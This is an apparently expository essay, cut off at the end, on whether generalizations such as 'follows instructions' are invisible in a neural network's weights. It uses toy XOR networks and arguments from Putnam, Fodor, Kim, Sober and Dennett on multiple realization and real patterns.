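# Whether Higher-Level Generalizations About a Neural Network Are Lost in a Description of Its Weights

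## What it means for a generalization to be invisible in the weights

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit influences the next. A training procedure produces these weights, so nobody writes them by hand. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks with billions of weights. People who use and study these models say that a model "follows instructions" or "tracks syntax", which means roughly that it handles grammatical relations such as the one between a verb and its subject. No weight is labelled "instruction" or "verb". Whether such generalizations are therefore lost in a description of the weights depends largely on what "lost" or "invisible" means, and either word can refer to at least four different claims.

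### Units, weights and activations

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes the basic parts of a neural network in terms that still apply. Every unit has a numerical value, its activation. The influence of one unit on another is the first unit's activation times the weight of the connection between them. The receiving unit adds up these influences and a constant of its own (the bias), then applies a fixed formula to the sum. A common formula is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Input units take their activations from outside the network, output units hold the result, and the units in between are called hidden units. Training sets the connection strengths and the biases, and "weights" here means both.

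Training usually starts from random weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the standard procedure as putting an example on the input units, comparing the output with the desired output, adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer, and repeating this, often hundreds of thousands of times. For a language model, the desired output is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists later stages, including instruction tuning, in which the model learns from instructions paired with responses. It gives Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, as an example of size.

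Weights and activations are easy to confuse. The weights are fixed once training ends, whereas the activations last only while the network processes a particular input and differ from one input to the next. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a user's prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

### What the weights fix

A network's architecture specifies which units feed which others and what formula each applies. The architecture and the exact value of every weight together make up what can be called the weight-level description. Given an input, this description determines the result of every arithmetic step in the network.

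A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program then uses a random number to pick a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The weight-level description, the prompt and the random draws therefore jointly determine the text. Always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, removes the need for random draws. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a way to keep the draws but make them repeatable in SGLang, a widely available program for serving models.

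On a commercial service, the same prompt can still give different answers, even under greedy decoding. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast software, the order depends on how many requests are being processed together, and that a last-digit difference can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. The company Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), names varying server load as the main cause. More precise arithmetic almost removes the effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found near-zero variance with 32-bit numbers across twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. Strictly, then, the weights fix the output once the description also includes the order and precision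 of the arithmetic. Those details concern software and chips, a level below the weights, and adding them does not help anyone get from the weights to the concept of an "instruction".

### A list of numbers and a sentence about grammar

A 1991 experiment by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman shows how much the two kinds of description differ. Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences built from 23 English words. The grammar allowed relative clauses of any depth, as in "Any man that chases dogs that chase cats … runs", where "runs" has to agree with "man" despite the plural nouns in between. Elman tested whether, at each point in a sentence, the output units for grammatical continuations were active and all the others inactive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he obtained networks that passed this test perfectly, even on sentences outside the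 training set.

"This network makes the verb agree with its subject" is a higher-level generalization because it describes what the network does over many inputs, including sentences nobody has ever typed in, without mentioning weights. The weight-level description of the same network is a table of numbers. The question is hard because a reader could study that table for a long time without suspecting that it has anything to do with English, yet the table and the rules for using it produce every prediction the generalization is about.

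### Two networks that agree on four inputs

Elman's network is too big to work through on paper, but a toy will do. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and ask for an output of 1 exactly when one of the two is on. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. Here are two networks for it, each with two hidden units:

- Network 1: ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- Network 2: ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

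In network 1 all four incoming weights are 1, the biases are 0 and −1, and the outgoing weights are 1 and −2. In network 2 the incoming weights are 1 and −1 for the first hidden unit and −1 and 1 for the second, both biases are 0, and both outgoing weights are 1. The activations come out like this:

| x1, x2 | Network 1, hidden units | Network 1, output | Network 2, hidden units | Network 2, output |
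|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The networks give identical outputs on the four binary inputs. On the non-binary input in the last row, network 1 gives 1 and network 2 gives 0.

### Differences that matter and differences that don't

Some changes to the weights leave the network's function unchanged. If we double the incoming weights of network 1's first hidden unit, whose bias is 0, and halve its outgoing weight, its contribution becomes ½·ReLU(2x1 + 2x2). Since ReLU(2z) is always 2·ReLU(z), this equals the old contribution for every possible input, binary or not. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows more generally that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias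 by any positive factor α, and dividing its outgoing weight by α, leaves the function unchanged. Swapping the two hidden units, along with all their weights, also leaves it unchanged, because the order of a sum doesn't matter.

These two operations alone yield an enormous number of weight lists for a single function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free scaling factor for each hidden unit and d! orderings for a layer of d units. A layer of ten units already has 3,628,800 orderings, before any rescaling. Reordering works for every activation formula, but rescaling needs one that behaves like ReLU under multiplication. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes that a quantity that changes when the function does not is a property of the particular weights chosen and gives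 no information about what the network has learned. An argument based on "the same behavior, but different numbers" should therefore not rely on this trivial kind of variation.

Reordering and rescaling cannot turn network 1 into network 2, because those steps preserve the output on every input and the two networks give different outputs at (0.5, 0.5). Network 1's hidden units depend only on the sum of the inputs, so they take the same values for (1, 0) and (0, 1). In network 2, the hidden units take different values for those two inputs but the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). It is fair to say that the two networks compute XOR by different methods.

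For many ReLU networks, two networks with the same architecture that use different methods must give different outputs on some input, at least if a different method means weights that reordering and rescaling cannot match. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) reports a proof by Rolnick and Kording that, under certain conditions, the function a network computes determines its weights except for order and scale. The input on which the two networks differ may be one that nobody ever uses.

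One network may fit several descriptions of its method, even under strict criteria. Network 1's first hidden unit can be described as a counter, since its activation is 0, 1 or 2 according to how many inputs are on. If any positive activation counts as a yes, the unit can also be described as a detector of "at least one on". The second hidden unit then detects "both on", and the output is "at least one, but not both". Both descriptions fit all four cases. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in trained networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. For XOR, they used a network with two hidden layers of three units, small enough for an exhaustive search of its parts, and tested two candidate algorithms against it. Both matched perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

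### Four readings of "invisible"

On the *entailment reading*, the claim that a generalization is invisible in the weights means that the weight-level description does not determine whether the generalization is true. For the toy networks, the description does determine this. If every input is either 1 (on) or 0 (off), four short calculations show that the output is 1 exactly when one input is on.

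The weights can settle whether a generalization is true only after somebody supplies a definition of its terms, a range of inputs and a standard of success. The sentence "the output is 0 whenever the two inputs are equal" is true of both networks if the inputs are binary, but only of network 2 if they can be any numbers, even though the weights are the same in either case. Defining "instruction" and "subject" takes even more outside information, because these terms refer to a language that people speak. If a prompt asks for "Chop the garlic finely" in Hindi, the weights determine the reply, but whether the reply is a translation depends partly on facts about Hindi. Elman supplied the definitions, the range of inputs and the standard of success for his network. The psychologist Gary Marcus later objected that networks like Elman's do not generalize to sentences with new vocabulary. The two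 could agree about every weight and still disagree about whether the network has mastered the grammar, because they have different ranges of sentences in mind.

The *kind reading* concerns many networks at once. It says that the networks of which the generalization is true share no property that can be stated in weight-level terms, except a list of cases: this network, or that one, or that one. Philosophers speak of multiple realization when different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level property, and Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor built well-known arguments on it about minds and brains. Rescaled copies of network 1 lend the kind reading no support, since "network 1, up to order and positive rescaling" is a perfectly good weight-level property that covers them all. Networks 1 and 2 together are a better test. Do they share anything besides the outputs? In a sense, yes. Write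 u and v for a hidden unit's incoming weights, b for its bias and a for its outgoing weight. In both networks, summing over the hidden units,

- a·ReLU(b) adds up to 0,
- a·ReLU(u + b) adds up to 1,
- a·ReLU(v + b) adds up to 1,
- a·ReLU(u + v + b) adds up to 0.

These are conditions only on the weights. Defenders of the kind reading have an important reply, which is that the conditions just restate the four lines of the XOR table with letters in place of the inputs, and that no one would have picked out this set of weights without already having XOR in mind.

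The idea of a projectable predicate, one whose observed instances support predictions about new instances, can make this more precise. Someone who has tasted three lemons from a crate and found them sour can expect the fourth to be sour. If the three sour things were instead a lemon, a jar of pickles and a bottle of vinegar, with nothing in common except being part of Tuesday's shopping, they would give no reason to expect the carton of milk in the same bag to be sour. So "is a lemon" is projectable with respect to taste, but not "is part of Tuesday's shopping". Being on a mere list of networks seems like being part of Tuesday's shopping. But whether a predicate is projectable depends on what one wants to predict with it, and the higher-level predicate "computes XOR" can fail too. Network 1 computes XOR and outputs 1 at (0.5, 0.5), while network 2 also computes XOR but gives a different output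 there.

The *cost reading* says that no feasible procedure can extract the generalization from the weights, even if the weights settle it. This is false of the toy networks, where the extraction takes a minute with a pencil. But the number of cases to check grows very fast. Even Elman's tiny vocabulary of 23 words makes about 1.7 × 10²⁷ strings of twenty words, far too many to check one at a time. This does not establish the cost reading, because there may be a better method than trying every input. It does show that the cost reading could still be true of a network when the entailment reading is false.

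Finally, on the *explanation reading*, a weight-level account of the behavior omits what explains its generality, even if the weights settle the matter and working it out takes little computation. For example, when both inputs to network 1 are on, the hidden activations are 2 and 1, so the output is 2 − 2·1 = 0. Three similar calculations complete the account for binary inputs, but it then consists of four separate sums that happen to come out right. We can cover all four cases at once by saying that the first hidden unit counts the inputs that are on, and the second activates only when the count exceeds one and subtracts two from the output for each further input. This description also lets us predict the effect of a change, which the four sums do not. If we add a third input with the same incoming weights and switch all three on, the count is 3, so the output should be 3 − 2·2 = −1, which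 is what the formula gives.

The kind reading fails for rescaled copies of network 1 because they share a weight-level property, but the complaint about the four sums still applies to every copy. The obvious objection to the complaint is that the remark about counting came straight from the weights: four incoming weights of 1, a bias of −1, and an outgoing weight of −2. If so, the person with the four sums already had the explanation and just hadn't done the algebra. Daniel Dennett's notion of a real pattern, a regularity that allows a shorter description of the data than a case-by-case list, is one attempt to say what such a person has missed.

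## The argument from multiple realization and its critics

Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor wrote about minds and brains rather than trained networks, but they started from a similar problem to that of the person with the four XOR sums, who has a complete lower-level account and still seems to be missing something. Both opposed reductionism, roughly the view that physics can in principle explain everything that the special sciences explain (those other than fundamental physics, such as psychology and economics). Their arguments differ and support different readings of "invisible", although philosophers often treat them as a single argument under the name "multiple realization".

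### Putnam's peg

In *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975), Putnam asks why a cubical peg goes through a square hole in a board but not through a round one. As Sober restates the example in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (1999), the square hole is one inch on a side, the round hole is one inch across, and the peg measures 15/16 of an inch on each edge.

The peg fits through the square hole because it is slightly narrower than the hole, but the diagonal of its face, about 1.33 inches, is too long for the round one, and both peg and board are rigid. A physicist could in principle reach the same result by listing every particle in the peg and the board and calculating from the laws of physics where the particles can go. Putnam did not dispute that this calculation would be correct. He said that it would not explain the result, or would at best be a "terrible" explanation,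 because it hides the few relevant facts among many irrelevant ones. The geometric explanation also covers a steel peg, a plastic peg and the same peg with one molecule out of place. Putnam considered this generality an objective merit because science looks for laws, and general explanations reveal them.

This is an argument only for the explanation reading, not for the other three. Putnam grants that the particles determine what the peg will do, and he does not object to the length of the calculation. His point may not depend on multiple realization. Sober points to a footnote in which Putnam wrote that, even if human psychology could exist only in ordinary protoplasm, identifying psychological states with their physical realizations would have no explanatory value in psychology. By the same reasoning, even if all instruction-following networks turned out to share a simple weight-level property,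 Putnam could still object to a weight-by-weight account of what they do.

Putnam had already used the peg example in 1973, and Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism* made two objections to that version. First, one can hold that every such deduction explains, and that the particle account explains without being revealing. Second, reduction means deriving one set of laws from another, so a derivation may be a reduction even if nobody finds it revealing.

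The 1973 paper also contained an argument closer to the entailment reading. Putnam held that the laws of economics do not follow from physics alone, because deriving them requires assumptions that are accidental from the standpoint of physics. For instance, information about the structure of brains does not imply that capitalist production relations exist. Lugg replied that ordinary reductions within physics need such assumptions too. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from Newton's only approximately, and only with the added assumptions that the central mass is much larger than the others and that all the masses are far apart. Likewise, nobody can deduce the pressure of a gas without facts about its container.

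For a network, the range of inputs corresponds to the container, because it has to be added to the list of weights. If needing this addition meant that a generalization was lost in the weights, planetary orbits would be lost in Newtonian mechanics, which hardly anyone believes.

### Fodor's argument about kinds

Fodor argued more specifically against the doctrine that every law of a special science corresponds to a law of physics. Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives a case in which this sort of reduction works. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles in anything sour. Chemists identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, the sour taste with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and derive the cooks' law from what they know about chemical bonds.

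Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, wrote out the general pattern. Suppose that a special science has the law S1 → S2, meaning that any situation of kind S1 brings about a situation of kind S2. Reducing it to physics takes three more laws:

- S1 ↔ P1, a "bridge law" that ties S1 to a physical kind, P1
- S2 ↔ P2, a bridge law that ties S2 to a physical kind, P2
- P1 → P2, a law of physics

"Baking soda is NaHCO₃" is an everyday example of a bridge law. The argument depends on the requirement that P1 and P2 be kinds, which for Fodor means roughly that they are properties of the sort that physical laws mention. Having at some time traveled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower is not a kind, because no law of nature applies to objects on that account. Fodor admitted that his definition is circular, because people who disagree about what is a kind will probably disagree about what is a law.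 He also required bridge laws to hold in every physically possible case, including cases that never happen.

Gresham's law, the rule in economics that bad money drives out good, is about monetary exchanges. Some of these involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a check. Fodor was willing to believe that every such exchange is a physical event and obeys the laws of physics, a view he called token physicalism. But as far as anyone can tell, the only physical description that covers them all is a disjunction, a list joined by "or": wampum changes hands in this way, or dollar bills in that way, or ink ends up on a check, and so on. An immortal "econophysicist" could complete the list after the last exchange in history, but it would still leave out the currencies that people could have invented and didn't, so it would not give a bridge law.

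The remaining step is the claim that a disjunction of kinds is not itself a kind. Fodor took it to be a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat. He did not think there was a further law that "sunlight on green plants or friction" causes "carbohydrate synthesis or heat", although the combined statement is true. If he is right, the long list of physical descriptions for "monetary exchange" cannot appear in a physical law, so Gresham's law has no counterpart in physics, even though physics covers every exchange to which it applies.

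Fodor expected the same of psychology, because nervous systems may reach one psychological result by many neural routes and because machines without neurons may have psychological states. He concluded that progress in computer simulation could undermine the classical doctrine of the unity of science. He considered it "finally an empirical question" whether every special-science kind matches a physical kind, and he did not claim to have refuted the doctrine by argument alone.

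This supports the kind reading but not the entailment reading, since Fodor accepted that physics covers each individual event. He also refused to base his argument on anything like the cost reading. If the only trouble were that neurons are small and hard to get at, psychology would be needed only until neurologists had better instruments. Fodor thought that even perfect instruments might not help, because neurology may not contain the categories that psychology needs.

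### Laws with exceptions

The three-law pattern creates a problem for reductionists. If the bridge laws and the physical law all hold without exception, then S1 → S2 must too, but psychological laws have exceptions. For example, people have lapses that a physiologist can explain but that are of no interest to psychologists.

Fodor's looser picture allows a higher-level generalization to have exceptions while every physical law holds. Suppose that S1 can take any of three physical forms. Physical laws lead from two of the forms to something that counts as S2, but no law leads there from the third, so S1 → S2 fails whenever S1 takes the third form. Economists could remove such exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but they would then have no generalizations left to make about money.

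The account fits language models rather well if different prompts to one model are treated as the different physical forms. A model that "follows instructions" sometimes ignores one, even though the arithmetic that produces its output works as it always does. Explaining why the model ignored the request requires looking below the level of "instructions", but dropping the generalization because of the failure would lose the predictions it gets right.

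### Weights in place of physics

Fodor's argument carries over to networks premise by premise, and the premises turn out to be claims of very different sorts.

| Fodor's premise | The same premise for networks | What sort of claim it is |
|---|---|---|
| Every event that falls under a special-science law is a physical event. | Whenever a network follows an instruction, what happens is arithmetic on its weights and activations. | True of any artificial network by construction |
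| Reduction requires a physical kind for each higher-level kind. | "Follows instructions" must match one weight-level kind in all possible networks. | A decision about what "reduction" means |
| Higher-level kinds support predictions about new cases. | What researchers learn about some instruction-following networks holds for others. | Empirical |
| The physical forms of a higher-level kind have nothing else in common. | The weights of instruction-following networks have nothing in common apart from the resulting behavior. | Empirical |
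| A disjunction of kinds is not a kind. | A list of weight settings joined by "or" supports no predictions about networks outside the list. | Partly philosophical, partly empirical |

If all five hold, the generalization has no counterpart among generalizations about weights.

The four equations for XOR given earlier are consistent with Fodor's argument. They are an algebraic version of the econophysicist's list, and he conceded from the start that such a list must exist if physics is general. To refute him, someone would have to find a weight-level condition that was also useful for another purpose, such as predicting how the networks respond to further training.

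The two empirical premises are somewhat in tension. ReLU networks of the same architecture that give the same output for every possible input often have the same weights, up to order and scale. The argument therefore depends on networks that share the generalization but give different outputs for some other inputs, as networks 1 and 2 do. Researchers can look for such cases by training one architecture many times from different random starts. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon used two trained networks for a similar philosophical purpose in 1990.

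A person who cares about only one model can also avoid the whole argument. Sober discusses an old reply to Putnam and Fodor, that human pain, or some still narrower type, is what gets reduced, rather than pain in general. By analogy, "follows instructions" might have no weight-level counterpart across all networks while "follows instructions, in this network" has one. Sober comments that there are many questions about reduction and that answering one does not answer the rest. An engineer who wants to repair one model is asking only about that network, and the kind reading does not prevent a reduction there, whereas someone who hopes to apply a finding from this year's model to next year's is asking about networks in general.

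### Jade

In 1992, Jaegwon Kim used Fodor's own premise to argue against him. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. Suppose a thousand samples of jade are all green, and all happen to be jadeite. These samples give no reason to expect nephrite to be green. So "jade" is not a projectable predicate, because it covers a disjunction of unlike things. Kim argued that the same reasoning applies to pain. If pain is equivalent, as a matter of law, to a disjunction of physical states as unlike each other as the two minerals, then "pain" should project no further than the disjunction does. Kim concluded that psychology breaks up into local sciences, one for each type of physical structure, and that there are no general psychological laws for a physical description to leave out.

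For predicting how a network responds to non-binary inputs, "computes XOR" is like "jade", because a thousand tests on copies of network 1 would be no guide to how network 2 responds.

Fodor replied in 1997 that Kim had assumed what he needed to show. Jade may be a mere disjunction, with no laws about jade as such. Whether pain is like that depends on whether psychologists find laws about it that hold across different physical structures. If they do, "pain" is projectable, however untidy the list of structures is. Fodor agreed that it is mysterious why such varied structures should obey the same laws. Loewer (2009) recounts in *Why is there anything except physics?* that Fodor ended up asking the question in that title and admitted that he did not know the answer.

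Sober, a critic of Fodor, gives an example that supports him here. Models of how altruism evolves use the concept of fitness, which has a different physical basis in different organisms. Biologists have many well-confirmed models of this sort, but Sober thought in 1999 that in cognitive science they were mostly a hope for the future. So a predicate can be scientifically useful even if its physical basis is varied. The example doesn't settle whether "follows instructions" is like "fitness" or like "jade". A test would be to find something true of a few instruction-following networks, other than the behavior that defines the term, and check whether it holds for networks that nobody has examined yet.

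Sober attacked the last premise in the table more directly. The law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100 °C is in a way a disjunction too, since it covers 101 °C, 102 °C and so on. We have a short name for that list, "above 100 °C", and there seems to be no reason not to name the list of physical forms of money too. The natural reply is that water boils by the same process at each of those temperatures, while wampum and checks work by different processes. Sober accepted the difference but could not see why it should prevent a disjunction from appearing in a law. He noted that Fodor defended the premise by arguing that denying it would mean losing the link between kinds and laws. Sober thought this showed that the premise is convenient but did not show that it is true.

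Fodor later proposed a test, which Sober reports as allowing a disjunction in a bridge law if it also appears in laws at its own level. "Above 100 °C" passes because other physical laws include temperature thresholds. The four XOR equations seem to fail because it is hard to think of any other generalization about weights in which they would appear.

Fodor also made a new argument in the same period, about which hypothesis to prefer. Suppose five networks answer requests in Hindi. A cautious hypothesis is that networks with any of these five weight settings answer requests in Hindi. A bolder one is that all five are instruction-followers and that instruction-followers answer requests in Hindi. The bolder hypothesis implies the cautious one and also covers a sixth instruction-follower with quite different weights. Fodor thought that, other things being equal, good inductive practice favors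 the stronger claim compatible with the evidence. Sober denied that the two hypotheses compete, and pointed out that anyone can strengthen a hypothesis by adding an irrelevant claim. He also argued that even if the bolder hypothesis deserves acceptance, a reductionist can still explain it in lower-level terms. That last reply seems right for a trained network, but a reductionist who gives it concedes that the bolder hypothesis was worth having, and no one would have thought of that hypothesis from a list of five weight settings.

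### Depth and generality

Sober begins his case against Putnam by comparing the peg's particles with its color. Saying that the peg fits the square hole because it is green explains nothing, since color has no influence on where the peg can go. The particles do have an influence. They look irrelevant only under a test that treats them like the color, which is whether the peg would still have gone through if they had been different and its dimensions had stayed the same.

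To favor the dimensions over the particles, one would also have to ask what would have happened if the dimensions had been different and every particle had stayed the same. That situation is impossible, and the standard logic of counterfactuals counts any claim about what would happen in an impossible situation as trivially true, including the claim that the peg would still have fitted. The same problem arises for networks, because nobody can change whether network 1's hidden unit adds up its inputs without changing the weights.

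A general explanation can also conceal something important. In another of Sober's examples, cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens. Write P for smoking, Q for lung cancer, and A1 and A2 for the two substances. Then

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A1) · Pr(A1 | P) + Pr(Q | A2) · Pr(A2 | P).

If, to use invented figures, A1 carries a 30% risk and A2 a 10% risk, and each is in half of all cigarettes, the general law gives smokers a risk of 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 20%. That average is correct, but no smoker whose cigarettes contain only one of the substances has a 20% risk. The two substances might also cause tumors that need different treatments. Similarly, if some of the networks that pass a grammar test used a method that fails on long sentences, the statement "networks that pass this test get long sentences right 80% of the time" could be accurate but a poor guide to any particular network.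 Looking at that network's weights might show which method it uses.

Sober concluded that generality and depth are both virtues of an explanation, and that no objective rule ranks them. He agreed that unity counts in favor of believing a theory. In the peg case, however, both explanations are true, and the choice between them depends only on how much detail one wants.

Putnam's defenders have a fair answer to at least part of this. Putnam can include the choice of carcinogen because it changes the risk, and he can leave out the position of one molecule in the peg because moving it doesn't change which hole the peg fits. Whether a detail affects the outcome is an objective question, and philosophers who hold that a cause should be proportional to its effect have tried to base a rule on this. The explanation reading needs a rule of this kind, because without one the complaint about the four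 XOR sums is only a preference for shorter answers.

Sober thinks the defenders of multiple realization are themselves committed to one form of reductionism. If the lower-level facts at a given moment determine the higher-level facts at that moment, then adding the higher-level facts to a complete lower-level description does not change the probability of any later event. For instance, a language model's weights and the text so far already fix its next-token probabilities, so adding the fact that the model follows instructions does not change them. That fact is useful only to someone who can't do the calculation or hasn't done it.

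Finally, Sober noted that later writers had begun to use multiple realization to support a different claim, that higher-level sciences capture patterns "invisible" to a lower-level science. If someone asks what pineapples and prime numbers have in common, "each is a pineapple or a prime number" can only be a joke. On this view, a long physical disjunction likewise fails to identify what the realizations of a higher-level property have in common. Sober left open whether the claim is right, but insisted that it concerns what a lower-level science can describe, whereas Putnam and Fodor had been arguing about what it can explain.

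### How common is multiple realization?

Much of this dispute presupposes that different structures produce the same higher-level properties. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that this happens less often than philosophers assume, because not every physical difference is relevant. Two corkscrews of the same design, one red and one black, are not two ways of realizing a corkscrew. A lever corkscrew and a rack-and-pinion corkscrew are a better example, because they differ in how they pull corks. Polger and Shapiro require differences of this kind, and they conclude that many well-known examples about brains lack them.

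Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett defend a more permissive standard, on which a higher-level property is multiply realized whenever two individuals have it in virtue of different lower-level properties. By that standard, multiple realization occurs throughout the sciences.

The choice of standard affects which networks count as multiple realizations. A rescaled copy of network 1 looks like a second realization of XOR on a permissive standard, but it is more like the black corkscrew on Polger and Shapiro's. Networks 1 and 2 plausibly differ by either standard. Multiple realization is easy to find on a permissive standard, but some of the cases, such as the rescaled copies, do not help Fodor. To support the kind reading, someone would have to show that trained networks differ by the stricter standard.

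William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raised a related doubt in 1999. They argued that philosophers imagine brain states as purely physical and chemical, whereas neuroscientists also use function to divide the brain into areas. Once function counts, different people and even different species may share the same brain states. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reply that artificial networks show the limits of this argument. A network and a human could share a "brain area" only if the area were defined by its function alone, and such an area could exist in silicon or in anything else. Multiple realization would remain, one level further down. Similarly, if part of a network is labeled a "subject detector", the claim that all grammatical networks have one is informative only if the detectors have something in common besides their function.

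### Does multiple realization make the weights irrelevant?

McGrath and Russin mainly argue that even if many different structures could do the same thing, it does not follow that studying any one of them is a waste of time. They distinguish ontological autonomy, which means that psychological kinds are not identical with kinds at the level of the brain, from methodological autonomy, which means that people can and must study the mind without studying the brain. They accept that multiple realization supports ontological autonomy, given plausible further premises such as Fodor's about disjunctions, but argue that it gives no support to methodological autonomy.

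Their example is chess. People play it with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so no physical property makes something a pawn. A student of pawn strategy can ignore the material because they already know the rules. Someone who had to work out the rules by watching games would be foolish to ignore the pieces, because if everything in the front row has the same size and shape, that is a strong hint that those pieces all move in the same way. Coconuts might not provide this hint, but it is still worth using when it is available.

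People who study a trained network usually have to infer its method, because nobody has written it down. The description of network 1 as counting came from its weights, and the existence of network 2 does not make that description less accurate.

McGrath and Russin use the distinction to answer a well-known 1988 attack on neural networks by Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks offer at best an implementation of classical symbolic computation, the rule-based manipulation of structured symbols. If so, the success of networks would have no bearing on theories of cognition, much as a computer's wiring has no bearing on a theory of its software. McGrath and Russin think the attack had some force at the time, because many defenders of neural networks wanted to discard notions like syntactic structure altogether. If a language model produces good sentences because it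 implements syntactic structure, its success supports the theory of syntax and gives no reason to abandon it.

The further claim that we can learn nothing from implementations relies on methodological autonomy. McGrath and Russin add that it equivocates between two senses of "implementation". In the strict sense, a device carries out a computation that somebody has already specified completely, so nothing about the device could change the specification. In the loose sense, a network implements something like "compositional structure" (in which the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement). Nobody has specified that notion completely, so the network may implement it in a way that surprises the theorist. Fodor and Pylyshyn need the loose sense to count networks as implementations at all, but calling them "mere" implementations requires the strict sense.

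None of this guarantees that a given network's weights will be informative. McGrath and Russin say that this depends on whether people can extract a description of function from that particular structure, not on how many other structures could do the same job. Even if Fodor is right that "follows instructions" matches no kind of weight setting, examining one model's weights could still be the best way to find out what following instructions amounts to in that model.

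## Dennett's real patterns and the observer who misses them

Putnam thought a physicist could calculate where a peg will go without explaining why it goes there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and claimed that an observer who predicts every physical event correctly can still miss something objective. He first argued for this with stories about such observers, and later tried to define what they miss by comparing the lengths of descriptions.

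### Martians on Wall Street

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its material makeup. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its designer intended. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

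Robert Nozick had suggested a difficulty. Suppose that Martians can predict the closing figures on Wall Street days ahead by following subatomic particles. They would have no use for the intentional stance, so perhaps beliefs and desires exist only for observers as limited as we are. Dennett answered with the example of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords, but countless other movements, even another person's, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't notice this, Dennett wrote, "they have failed to see a real pattern".

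He also imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. Mrs. Gardner answers the phone and says that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and that he should pick up some wine. The human overhears her and predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by tracking particles, including those involved when the car slows down five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

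The Martians have unlimited computing power, so they can't be missing the pattern because finding it takes too much computation. They also know whether the trade will go through. They could calculate the effects of all the alternative finger movements too, which would give them a list like that of Fodor's econophysicist, but they still wouldn't know that each item on it is an order for 500 shares. The example therefore supports the explanation reading, with some help from multiple realization, but not the entailment reading.

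### Two black boxes

Dennett (1992) told a second story in *Two Black Boxes*, which began as a reply to a talk by Jaegwon Kim and later became a section of *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A wire connects two boxes. Box A has two buttons, a and b, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. In billions of trials, button a turns on the red light and button b the green one, with about one exception in a billion. Each press sends a string of 10,000 bits down the wire, and the string is almost never the same twice. Changing a single bit by hand nearly always turns on the amber light instead.

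Scientists open the boxes and find two ordinary computers running huge programs. They can trace every step from any string to its light. But they can predict which light a new string will turn on only by working through box B's program, and they don't know what all the "red" strings have in common.

The builders, Al and Bo, then arrive and explain how the boxes work. Each had spent years filling a database with facts about the world. Button a makes box A pick a sentence that its database counts as true, write it in English, encode it in ASCII (the standard computer code for letters), and send it. Box B translates the sentence into its own format and checks it against its own database. Red means true, green means false, and amber means the string is not a proper English sentence. From then on, anyone can make new red strings by encoding sentences such as "Whales don't fly".

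Dennett granted in a postscript that some "utterly inscrutable" property of the bits must also pick out the red strings. He denied that this property could replace the semantic description as a compact way to explain the regularity and produce new cases. His claim again fits the explanation reading, because box B's program and the string together determine which light comes on.

The scientists would have quickly recognized English if they had read the bits eight at a time as letters, so perhaps they lacked only a good hypothesis. Dennett can accept that, since the hypothesis they needed was about English, and they could have kept tracing circuits without ever thinking of it. A few of the "facts" in the databases were also wrong, so red does not exactly mean "true". A better definition is "a fairly short English sentence that box B's database counts as true". Making the higher-level description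 more accurate requires it to refer more to the particular machine.

### Bar codes with noise

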